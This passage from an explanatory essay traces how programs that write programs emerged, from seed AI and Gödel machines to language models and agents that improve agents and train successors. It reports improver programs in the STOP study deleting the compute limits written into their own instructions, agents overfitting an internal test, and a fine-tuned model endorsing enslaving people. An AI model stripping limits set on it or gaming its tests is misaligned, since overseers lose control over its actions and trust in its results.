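Linear programming was also an easy subject in that mathematicians had stated the problem exactly in the 1940s and knew how to prove that an answer was the best possible. Programmers then spent decades finding quicker ways to reach such an answer. Faster methods for a fully defined problem do not show that anybody knew what program to write for general intelligence.

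The same report says that algorithms for speech, translation and chess had improved greatly, but that the gain was hard to measure because much of it was in quality rather than speed. In the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), the computer scientist Edward Lazowska similarly pointed to recent progress in language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision as evidence that algorithms were improving quickly in those fields too.

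### How unevenly algorithms improve

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT made a much broader comparison in "How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (2021). They used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each for one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. For each family, they worked out how much new algorithms had reduced the number of steps needed to solve the problem.

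About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously. For problems with a million items, 30% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, and for problems with a billion items, 43% had.

Problem size matters because a better algorithm often changes how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose that one method takes n² steps for n items and a newer method takes n × log₂ n. The older method takes about 100 times as many steps for 1,000 items, 50,000 times as many for a million, and 33 million times as many for a billion. Faster hardware speeds up small and large problems by about the same factor.

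Sherry and Thompson mostly compared theoretical estimates of how the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger, and they studied algorithms that give exact answers. Their method therefore misses many of the practical refinements that made CPLEX faster, as well as most progress in speech recognition. Within those limits, their results contradict both Lanier's suggestion that core techniques in general had failed to keep up with hardware and Kurzweil's use of linear programming as a sample of all software.

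### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or because of "the nature of software itself". He wrote that this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts had any credibility. Better designers could overcome human error but not a difficulty inherent in software.

For some narrow problems, mathematicians have proved limits on how efficient software can be. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million, so no designer could improve on it much by this measure. Nobody has a comparable proof for an operating system or a word processor. Logicians have proved that no program can determine whether any given program does what it should in every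 case, but people and programs can still check many particular cases.

Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether the difficulty of extending large software is intrinsic. They would measure the work needed to add one new function to systems of different sizes without making them less reliable. The programmers would have to include hurried and unhurried teams, and eventually machines. If the work rose just as steeply with size for all of them, the difficulty would probably be intrinsic. If it rose steeply only for hurried people, better planning or better programmers could remove the difficulty.

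Careful teams made the shuttle software unusually reliable and Oberon unusually compact, which suggests that human choices account for part of the problem. Both teams, however, had more control over what their software had to do than most programmers have. Any designer whose program had to fit the world's changing rules would still face Brooks's essential difficulty. Deadlines might also remain if machines wrote the code, because companies would still compete to release new versions.

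## How a program that can program was obtained, 2001–2026

For about a decade after Lanier's manifesto, the people who took the problem of the starting software most seriously tried to specify that software before building anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the abilities it would need, and Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote a version in formal logic. The programs that now write other programs came instead from engineers who trained large neural networks on human writing, and then on problems whose answers a computer could check.

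### Seed AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. In an earlier mailing-list message, Yudkowsky had described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another list member asked how he was going to make a program "understand", a question close to Lanier's.

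Yudkowsky's answer was four abilities that he thought an AI had to acquire in order. It must first be able to represent a thing, which means having somewhere to store the information. Next it must notice simple relations, so that it can tell a sensible representation from random numbers. Then it must understand what the thing is for and why it has its features. It can invent only after that, by starting from a goal such as rapid transport and designing a bicycle. By this standard, EURISKO, which could store and alter its own heuristics, had the first ability and some of the second.

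He also separated the architecture of a mind from its content. Human genes contain a limited amount of information for wiring the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which then stores a lifetime of memories. The content is open-ended, but the architecture is limited, so people might be able to design it. This resembles Kurzweil's genome argument and has the same gap, because a small design can still be very hard to find.

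Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was a single seed AI that improved itself extremely quickly until it was superintelligent. For safety planning, he advised going further and assuming that a self-modifying system could start building up complexity before it had general intelligence, then reach superintelligence within weeks or hours. He compared this to designing a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. His four abilities remained requirements on paper because his Singularity Institute never built a seed AI.

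*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed work on self-improving software and, according to Zhang and colleagues, sorted the programs into three levels. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. At the middle level, it gets better at a task within a fixed method, with shrinking gains. At the highest level, it gets better at improving. Seed AI would be at the highest level, which Zhang and colleagues think no deployed system has convincingly reached.

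### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms about the hardware, the costs of computing and acting, the environment, and the machine's own initial code. A further axiom states the goal, for example the highest expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The search works as follows:

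1. The searcher runs a small program, called a proof technique, that proposes a replacement for the current software and writes a proof line by line. The only instructions for adding lines are valid ones, so the proof cannot contain a false step.
2. The searcher checks whether the last line is a "target theorem". This states that switching to the replacement now has a higher expected utility than keeping the current software.
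3. If so, the machine switches. The replacement may change anything, including the proof searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that the machine is not being greedy when it accepts the first improvement it can prove. Keeping the current software includes continuing to search, with everything the search would eventually find. To prove that switching now is better, the machine must therefore prove that it beats waiting for a better replacement. The same reasoning covers later changes. Schmidhuber explained for Serious Science that the machine makes its first change only if that change is also useful for the later ones that depend on it.

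The theorem assumes that people can state the goal formally and that the axioms are consistent. A machine could prove anything from contradictory axioms, including that a ruinous rewrite was useful. The axioms also have to describe the real hardware and environment correctly, or a valid proof may lead to a bad change. "Optimal" here means the best choice available to this proof searcher with these axioms, so the theorem holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and therefore never changes.

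Some proofs would be easy. If a rewrite makes one of the searcher's own subroutines twice as fast and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating its exact benefit. But Gödel showed that any consistent system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result, that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. Schmidhuber thought such results mattered little in practice, because they concern infinitely many cases and a real machine handles only a limited number.

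The time needed is a worse problem. Listing every proof in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher improves on this by dividing its time among proof techniques according to their probability, with more time for shorter ones. For a technique with probability P, the search takes about 1/P times as long as running that technique alone. If the programming language has 64 instructions and the technique that works is 50 instructions long, its probability is 1 in 64⁵⁰, and the search takes about 10⁹⁰ times as long as the technique itself.

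Computer scientists often ignore a factor like this because it stays the same as problems get harder. Schmidhuber, however, wrote that in earlier universal search methods such factors were typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and argued that his machine could reduce them by rewriting its own searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed.

Michael Zhang, then a PhD student in Toronto, wrote in his notes on the Gödel machine that assuming such a proof searcher "almost feels like cheating". He reasoned that if a Gödel machine would amount to a general AI, building one must be as hard as building a general AI, and that most of the difficulty is in the proof searcher. Schmidhuber had moved the problem of obtaining the starting software into the proof searcher.

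Schmidhuber was not troubled by changes that nobody can prove to be improvements, because "humans cannot do much either". This underestimates what people do without proofs. Engineers adopt a change because it works in tests, and undo it if it causes trouble. Schmidhuber's own 1997 method worked this way. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have since replaced proof with statistical estimates and tests.

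### Relying on a successor's proofs

A machine that designs its successor may have reason to check that the successor will pursue the same goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes it hard for an agent to give this approval.

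Suppose that the successor uses the same axioms as its designer and acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The designer should not have to predict each action, because a successor it could fully predict would hardly be more intelligent. The designer instead needs to prove a general rule that any action the successor proves safe is safe. But Löb showed that a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements that the system can prove. A system that proved this for every statement would prove everything, including falsehoods. The designer therefore cannot establish that its successor's proofs are reliable in general, even though both use the same axioms.

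The designer can rely on a successor with weaker axioms. Adding to a basic system T the axiom that T is consistent gives a stronger system, T+1, and repeating the step gives T+2 and T+3. An agent using T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1. The sequence ends after three generations. Each generation can also prove less than its designer, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to prove more.

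Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways round the obstacle, but neither suits a real machine. In the first, each system in an endless series can rely on the next as long as a special condition holds. In their example, such a system concludes that ordinary set theory is contradictory, which mathematicians do not believe. The second uses a number of remaining steps that the agent cannot determine, although people outside the system can show that it may be as large as they like.

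Schmidhuber's theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it assumes consistent axioms and a system like his cannot prove its own consistency. People who study the machine can take reassurance from the theorem, but it does not give the machine a general proof that its successor's reasoning is sound.

The obstacle applies to agents that demand certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties, and the paper sketches some first results of that kind. People, too, train their successors without proof that those successors reason soundly. The obstacle is therefore a serious problem for guaranteeing that a self-improving machine will stay safe, but a much smaller one for getting it to improve.

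### Machines of a more powerful class

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued more broadly in *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012) that no machine can build one from a more powerful class. Logicians rank machines by which problems they can solve, however long they take. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, but a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can. A Turing machine cannot decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop, but a hypothetical "hypercomputer" could. If every more intelligent generation had to belong to a higher class, then by his argument machines could not build even the first one.

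The argument fails because large gains are possible within one class. Merge sort is far more efficient on a long list than a method that compares every pair of items, though both run on the same machine. Deep Blue and the weakest chess program also belong to the same class. A successor would not have to solve any problem beyond a Turing machine to be a far better scientist or programmer than its designer.

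### Learning from text and code

Some of the people most worried about self-improving machines came to expect a less orderly beginning. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which concerned the renamed Singularity Institute, one participant said that the fastest way to build an AI with general human-level ability was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The participant thought this would be very different from anything people would design with safety in mind from the start.

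The programs that can program are learned software. People write a learning procedure, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters in a neural network. Training begins with a simple task, predicting the next piece of a text. Suppose a file of code contains "for i in range(" followed by "10". The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, perhaps 5% to "10". The procedure then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this for hundreds of billions of pieces of text.

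Training a network to predict text can produce some programming ability because of what programmers put in their files. They often write a comment describing a function, followed by the function itself. To predict the code well from the comment, the network must in effect turn a description into a program. Public collections of code also contain error reports next to the changes that fixed them. This material provides worked examples of most of what programmers do, although nobody wrote it to teach a machine.

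The code that people write for such a network can be short, and most of what the network can do comes from the training text. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanoGPT, which trains networks of this kind. It defines the network in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more, enough to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These lines depend on a large library of numerical software, and GPT-2 wrote poor code. Even so, Turing's hope that the program for a child machine would be short looks much better now than in 1950.

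Turing had planned to teach his child machine a language with rewards and punishments, and then to do the rest of the teaching in that language. Engineers reversed the order, training their networks first on text and later with rewards.

### Practice on checkable tasks

A network that predicts code well will also predict bad code, because people write plenty of it. Engineers therefore train the network further, first on examples of instructions carried out well, and then on tasks for which a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions and programming problems with tests.

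The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version of this training in its report on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The network makes several attempts at each problem, and the procedure weights each attempt by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. The procedure then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

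If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the network learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a network that already succeeds sometimes, which training on human text provides. Training one DeepSeek model this way, without examples of human reasoning at this stage, raised its score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This kind of training uses tests where Schmidhuber used proofs. Tests are much weaker, since a program can pass eight and fail the ninth, but a computer can run a test in seconds, and a network can learn from millions of them.

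### Codex and SWE-bench

OpenAI announced Codex in 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Mark Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks of the same design as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. They wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, so that the answers would not already be in the training data, and ran several tests on each solution.

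The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-3 solved none, although it had 175 billion parameters. Size mattered among networks with the same training, since a Codex with 12 million parameters solved only 2%. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2% of them at least once.

Codex could handle only short tasks. When Chen and colleagues asked it for programs that applied a chain of simple operations to a text, each extra operation cut the success rate to between a third and a half of its previous value, whereas a person who can program two such steps can usually program five.

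Carlos Jimenez and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *SWE-bench*. They collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects and that the projects' programmers had later fixed. A model receives the report and the project's code, often many thousands of lines, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It succeeds if the programmers' tests that failed before the human fix now pass and those that passed before still pass. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

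Later systems could search the files, run the code, read the error messages and try again. In 2024 OpenAI paid programmers to check the SWE-bench problems and released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that seemed clear and fair. Most developers then reported scores on this smaller set.

| Date | System | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Full set | 1.96% |
| Spring 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Full set | 12.5% |
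| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 49.0% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Verified | 72.5% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |

The rise from 2% to 81% somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the 500 selected problems were clearer than the original ones and the later systems had tools that Claude 2 lacked.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, saying that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. The company had examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests, for instance, required a detail that the problem report never mentioned. Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a perfect programmer who had not seen the tests might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models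 included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test, which made the highest scores hard to interpret.

Memorisation probably does not explain most of the earlier rise in scores, because the projects were already public when Anthropic trained Claude 2, which solved hardly any of the problems. But code can pass tests and still not be usable. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 18 tasks it had given to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR judged none of the passing solutions it reviewed ready to use, because they lacked documentation or adequate tests, or had other quality problems. Much stronger models have appeared since then, but this gap is a reason to examine finished work as well as scores.

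### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner reported on a much larger piece of work in July 2026. He created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and had written most of it in the language Zig. AI agents, supervised by people, ported its hundreds of thousands of lines to the language Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing a success for the kind of product his employer sells.

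Lanier thought programmers would avoid changes as large as this port. Many other programs depend on Bun, and in his terms it is one of the slow layers. If rewriting such a layer becomes easy, old code will put fewer limits on what people build on top of it.

But a port is an unusually good task for a machine. The old program shows what every part of the new one should do, and Bun already had a large collection of tests. People had already dealt with most of what Fred Brooks called the essential difficulty when they decided how Bun should behave. Much of what remained was accidental difficulty, due to the programming language. The agents had to keep a good design intact across an enormous amount of code, but they did not have to think of a better one. People chose the goal and supervised the result.

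### Lanier's and Kurzweil's expectations

Lanier was right that people could not write the starting software directly. Twenty-six years later, nobody has written down the rules by which a language model programs, and researchers understand only fragments of what the parameters do. He was also right that faster hardware would need "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". One was the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all of these models use.

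Lanier was wrong to treat the previous half century of software as a guide to the next. At 44, he told The Sun Magazine that anyone who expected a singularity in 2020 or 2030 had to believe that the quality of computation would automatically follow its quantity. Codex is a fair test of that belief. With the same training method and data, a network a thousand times larger solved 14 times as many problems, and nobody had to program the improvement. GPT-3, which was larger still, solved none. Quantity improved quality a great deal once people had found a suitable method and data, but achieved little on these problems without them.

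Kurzweil came closer on the method, since he expected self-organising programs that learn from examples. But his plan was mainly to copy the brain, which is not how language models were developed. Their designers borrowed the general idea of a network of simple units with adjustable connections, which dates from the 1940s. Like nearly everyone else in the dispute of 2000 and 2001, Kurzweil did not suggest that the text people were putting on the internet would become the main source of a machine's abilities.

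The date he gave for software able to match the brain, about 2030, has not yet arrived. The claim also requires more than writing programs, because a machine that designs its successor must also have a way to determine which program would be better.

### AI as human collaboration

Lanier later argued in "There Is No A.I.", an April 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*, that people should think of large language models, which combine work that people have done, as a new form of social collaboration. He accepted that the results were impressive and useful, but he did not regard them as the products of a new mind. He proposed "data dignity", under which people would trace an output to those whose work had most influenced it and give them credit, and sometimes money.

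The idea had a long history in his work. In his 2010 book, which *It's like poetry, they rhyme* quotes at length, he had complained that websites presented fragments of people's creativity as if they "might have fallen from the sky", which hid where they came from. Earlier still, he had told The Sun Magazine that no team of artists could make enough material for a worthwhile virtual world, even with computers doing the work, and that all its users would have to make it together. Programmers who shared their code similarly supplied material for language models, although most of them did not know it.

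Codex supports Lanier's account of where the ability to program comes from. A network trained on code written by millions of people could solve problems that a larger network with little code in its training could not. DeepSeek's model complicates this account because it improved by practising on its own attempts at checkable tasks, so some of its later skill did not come from imitating a human solution. But people had written the problems, as well as the text the model had to learn from before practice could help.

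Data dignity would also be hard to carry out. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and a line of generated code may reflect small contributions from thousands of people. Researchers can estimate which examples influenced an output, but for large models the estimates are uncertain and require a lot of computation.

Lanier's account changes who deserves credit for the starting software, but it does not show that such software cannot design a successor. Companies' products also result from human collaboration, and companies design better ones. If a language model produced a better one, the people who wrote the first model's training text would deserve as much credit as before, but that would not make the new model less capable.

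Lanier has kept returning to what machines do to the people who use them. In 2000, discussing Turing's test, he warned that people might make themselves less human to suit a machine. He raised the same worry in "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You" (*The New Yorker*, March 2025), about people who form romantic attachments to chatbots. In a 2008 debate, which *It's like poetry, they rhyme* transcribes in part, he and Yudkowsky argued about whether anybody could ever explain consciousness. Yudkowsky asked how Lanier could not know how consciousness works and still be sure that nobody could explain it to him. Lanier replied that it was like talking to a religious person. As in Lanier's exchange with Kurzweil, settling the question about consciousness would not settle whether a machine can write software.

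### Whether learned software is brittle

Lanier's complaint that "software breaks before it bends" was about programs that people write line by line. In the 2023 essay, he described older digital systems as brittle because they force people to conform to them, and thought that AI might end this if people used it well. A language model, for example, can usually follow a request that contains a spelling mistake.

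Learned software can also survive a great deal of damage. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh showed that they could set at least half the parameters of some very large language models to zero with little loss of accuracy, whereas an operating system would not work with half its lines deleted. A very few parameters, however, are critical. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing just one of these could leave a model with seven billion parameters unable to produce sensible text.

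Small changes in the input can have large effects too. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of questions, such as the spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy changed by as much as 76 percentage points. That model was much weaker than current ones, and newer models tend to vary less. Unlike a crashed program, which stops and often reports an error, a language model that has gone wrong usually still gives a fluent answer, so the user may not notice.

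For a program that is supposed to improve itself, the most important kind of brittleness is that changing one part can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, it gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that machines should enslave people. A programmer who changes a line of ordinary code can at least look up which other parts use it, but nobody can yet do this reliably for the parameters of a large network. Engineers therefore have to retrain the model and test it widely, and they may miss effects they did not think to test for.

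The programs these models write are as brittle as any other code. This matters much less when a failure is visible, because a model can run its code, read the error message and correct the mistake in seconds. A fault that no test reveals stays in the program, and other people start to build on it.

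## AI systems at work on their successors, 2023–2026

A language model that writes good code can also work on the programs that run, train and test language models. From 2023 researchers gave models this work in several forms, and they often used the name "self-improvement" for all of them. Four kinds of work need separating:

1. Changing the code around a model. The model stays the same, but the program that calls it gets better tools or instructions.
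2. Speeding up training. The next model costs less or arrives sooner, but it need not be more able.
3. Running experiments. An AI system tries changes to the way a model learns and keeps the ones that raise its score.
4. Choosing what the next model should be. This means deciding which abilities it needs, which ideas deserve a test and what counts as better.

To design their own successors as Lanier described, computers would have to make the design choices as well as carry them out. In most published work, people make those choices. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that nearly all describe improving a system against a fixed, external measure, usually with people auditing the results. To interpret a score from such an experiment, a reader needs to know what people kept fixed and who supplied the measure of success.

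### Code around a fixed model

A language model on its own turns one text into another. Programmers make it into an agent by writing code that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a file editor, and feeds the results back to it. Improving this code can raise the agent's score without changing the model's parameters.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could improve a program that improves code. They wrote a short program, the improver, that takes a piece of code and a rule for scoring it, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also code, they could then run it on itself.

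For this they needed a way to score improvers, so they took the average score of the solutions that an improver produced. If task i has the scoring rule uᵢ and the starting solution sᵢ, the score of an improver I over n tasks is

[u₁(I(s₁)) + u₂(I(s₂)) + … + uₙ(I(sₙ))] / n

In each round, the current improver prompted GPT-4 for higher-scoring versions of itself, and the best version became the improver for the next round.

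The main test was a puzzle about ten-bit strings, which a hidden rule labels according to whether certain bits include an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and a solution has to predict the labels of new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose during the first three rounds. One of the improved versions also beat the original improver on five other tasks. It scored 75.1% on a task about satisfying logical formulas, compared with 21.2% for the original, but gained only 1.5 percentage points on a task about assigning facilities to locations.

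The same procedure made the improver worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This resembles von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical size build machines simpler than themselves, but three models are too few to locate a threshold.

Zelikman and colleagues supplied the tasks, the scoring rules and the number of rounds, and GPT-4 itself never changed, so they wrote that STOP was not full recursive self-improvement. They also had a problem that Lenat had met with EURISKO. When they put limits on computing into the improver's own instructions, later versions removed those limits. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring rule, outside the code that the improver was rewriting.

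Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let an agent rewrite much more of its own code. They replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. They began with one simple agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each of the 80 rounds went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
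2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, and it tries more tasks if it does well.

The best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Picking the highest scorer out of many agents on 50 tasks favours lucky agents as well as good ones, which probably explains part of the difference between the two Polyglot results.

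The gain on SWE-bench also looks smaller beside human work. An agent designed by people had already reached 49.0% with the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a deliberately basic agent and, after about two weeks of computing, recovered ability that the model already had, reaching roughly the same score, though on a different selection of the problems.

The most useful result for Lanier's claim is that scores kept rising for longer when improved agents made the modifications than when the original agent made them all. In the version of the experiment that used only the original agent to make changes, scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The difference is evidence that the improved agents had become better at improving agents.

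In another version, Zhang and colleagues dropped the archive and always modified the latest working agent. That version also did worse, because one bad change made later ones harder. The archive helps answer Lanier's objection that evolution gets stuck at a local minimum. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, but the system could still build on them.

Most of the new features were sensible engineering. The best agents could view chosen lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a problem and then use a model to choose among them. The features also worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19.0% of the problems and the improved one solved 59.5%.

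People fixed the model, the benchmarks, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. A year later, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed selection rules in *FreeEvolve*. Their system chooses which candidates to pursue, how much evidence to collect and when to stop. It follows written search instructions, which a second process revises, scoring each revision by the agent it produces. Agents produced with the revised instructions scored 6.9 points higher than those produced with the originals. This is a working form of Schmidhuber's idea of evolving the method of evolution, but people still specify the goal, the data, the evaluator and the resource limits.

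### Faster training

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs. The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google's Gemini models receive earlier versions with their scores and suggest edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, then stores the promising ones for later rounds.

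An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, evolved functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions, and it works better with better models. This supports the suspicion that older evolutionary programs were weak largely because their changes were random.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method, from 1969, used 49. AlphaEvolve was also tried on more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on the best known solution in about 20% of them. A computer could score answers to all of these problems automatically, and Novikov and colleagues list the need for automatic scoring as the system's main limitation.

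AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, sped up the training of Gemini itself. Training a large network involves multiplying enormous matrices, which software divides into smaller blocks. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide them. The improved routine ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Running 23% faster cuts a routine's time by about 19%, so a saving of roughly 1% in total training time implies that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even if the routine had taken no time, a 100-day training run would still have lasted about 95 days. Google DeepMind also reported that this kind of optimisation now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of work by experts, which may matter more than the 1% saving.

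Anthropic has reported much larger speed-ups on a test in which its models try to speed up code that trains a small language model. By the company's own figures, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in roughly a year. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is real engineering progress, but a 52-fold gain is possible only if most of the original code's running time is wasted, and engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains the largest models.

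A faster training run doesn't make the resulting model more capable. A company could train the same model for less money, or use the savings to train a larger model or try more ideas. Only the last two would help produce a better successor, and people choose among the three.

### Training a model without supervision

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, gave AI agents the whole job of post-training Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, for a public competition on logical puzzles. Post-training is the further training that follows a model's first training on text. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked separately. One repeated the standard training to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training procedure. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

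The system had an internal test, which it could run itself, and the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Best internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system's final score ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The top human entry scored 0.87. No one intervened between the system's setup and its final submission.

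In the third round the agents learned to do well on the internal test, especially on puzzles about equations, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. In the fourth round the system stopped aiming for higher internal scores and looked instead for changes that might lower them but raise the leaderboard score, and this worked. Shi and colleagues regard the reversal as a discovery because the system had changed what it counted as evidence.

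That description is too favorable. People had given the system permanent rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for gaps between the two scores. The agents worked out which puzzles were misleading them and what to do about it, but they did not have to discover that the internal test could be misleading. The leaderboard score also helped guide the search, so the 0.86 was scored on puzzles that had already influenced the search. Shi and colleagues ran the experiment once, on one competition.

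People had also made the job easier by preparing and checking the base model, the data pipeline, the training code and the evaluation code before the first round. Every round started from this setup. Successful settings passed to the next round through the written instructions, but no agent continued training an earlier round's winning model. Shi and colleagues had first tried a design more like a human research team, in which specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work. It failed because unnoticed differences accumulated along with the intended changes, so nobody could tell which change had helped.

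Nemotron did not do the research that improved it. A second generation would require the newly trained model, or one like it, to take over the agents' work and do it better. Shi and colleagues also used the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. They had no human results to compare with, so they claimed only that the system could complete the work at that scale.

*EvoTrainer* (2026), like *A-Evolve-Training*, provides evidence that agents can compete with people at this task. It describes a system that changes both the model's training and the tools for diagnosing problems with it. On one software-engineering task, the system scored 4.39 percentage points higher than a training procedure that people had engineered.

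All such systems are limited by how few tests they can run. A training experiment on a model with 124 million parameters can take five minutes. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that an experiment on their 30-billion-parameter model is a thousand times as demanding. Their four rounds produced 32 candidates, while a typical run of Koza's genetic programming tested 25,000 programs. With so few tests, the agents had to make good guesses about what to try.

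*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose improvements, using predictions of how much each proposal would help. It checks these predictions against a small number of real training runs. This saves compute, but the proposals can be only as good as the predictions allow. A predictor that has learned from ordinary changes may misjudge unusual ideas, which most need a real test.

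### Research questions without a score

People had given all these systems a number to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without one. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers behind each paper knew the subject well enough to judge the agents' work.

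Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate credit for renting processors. It had full use of a computer and the web, and could create assistants and send drafts to AI reviewers.

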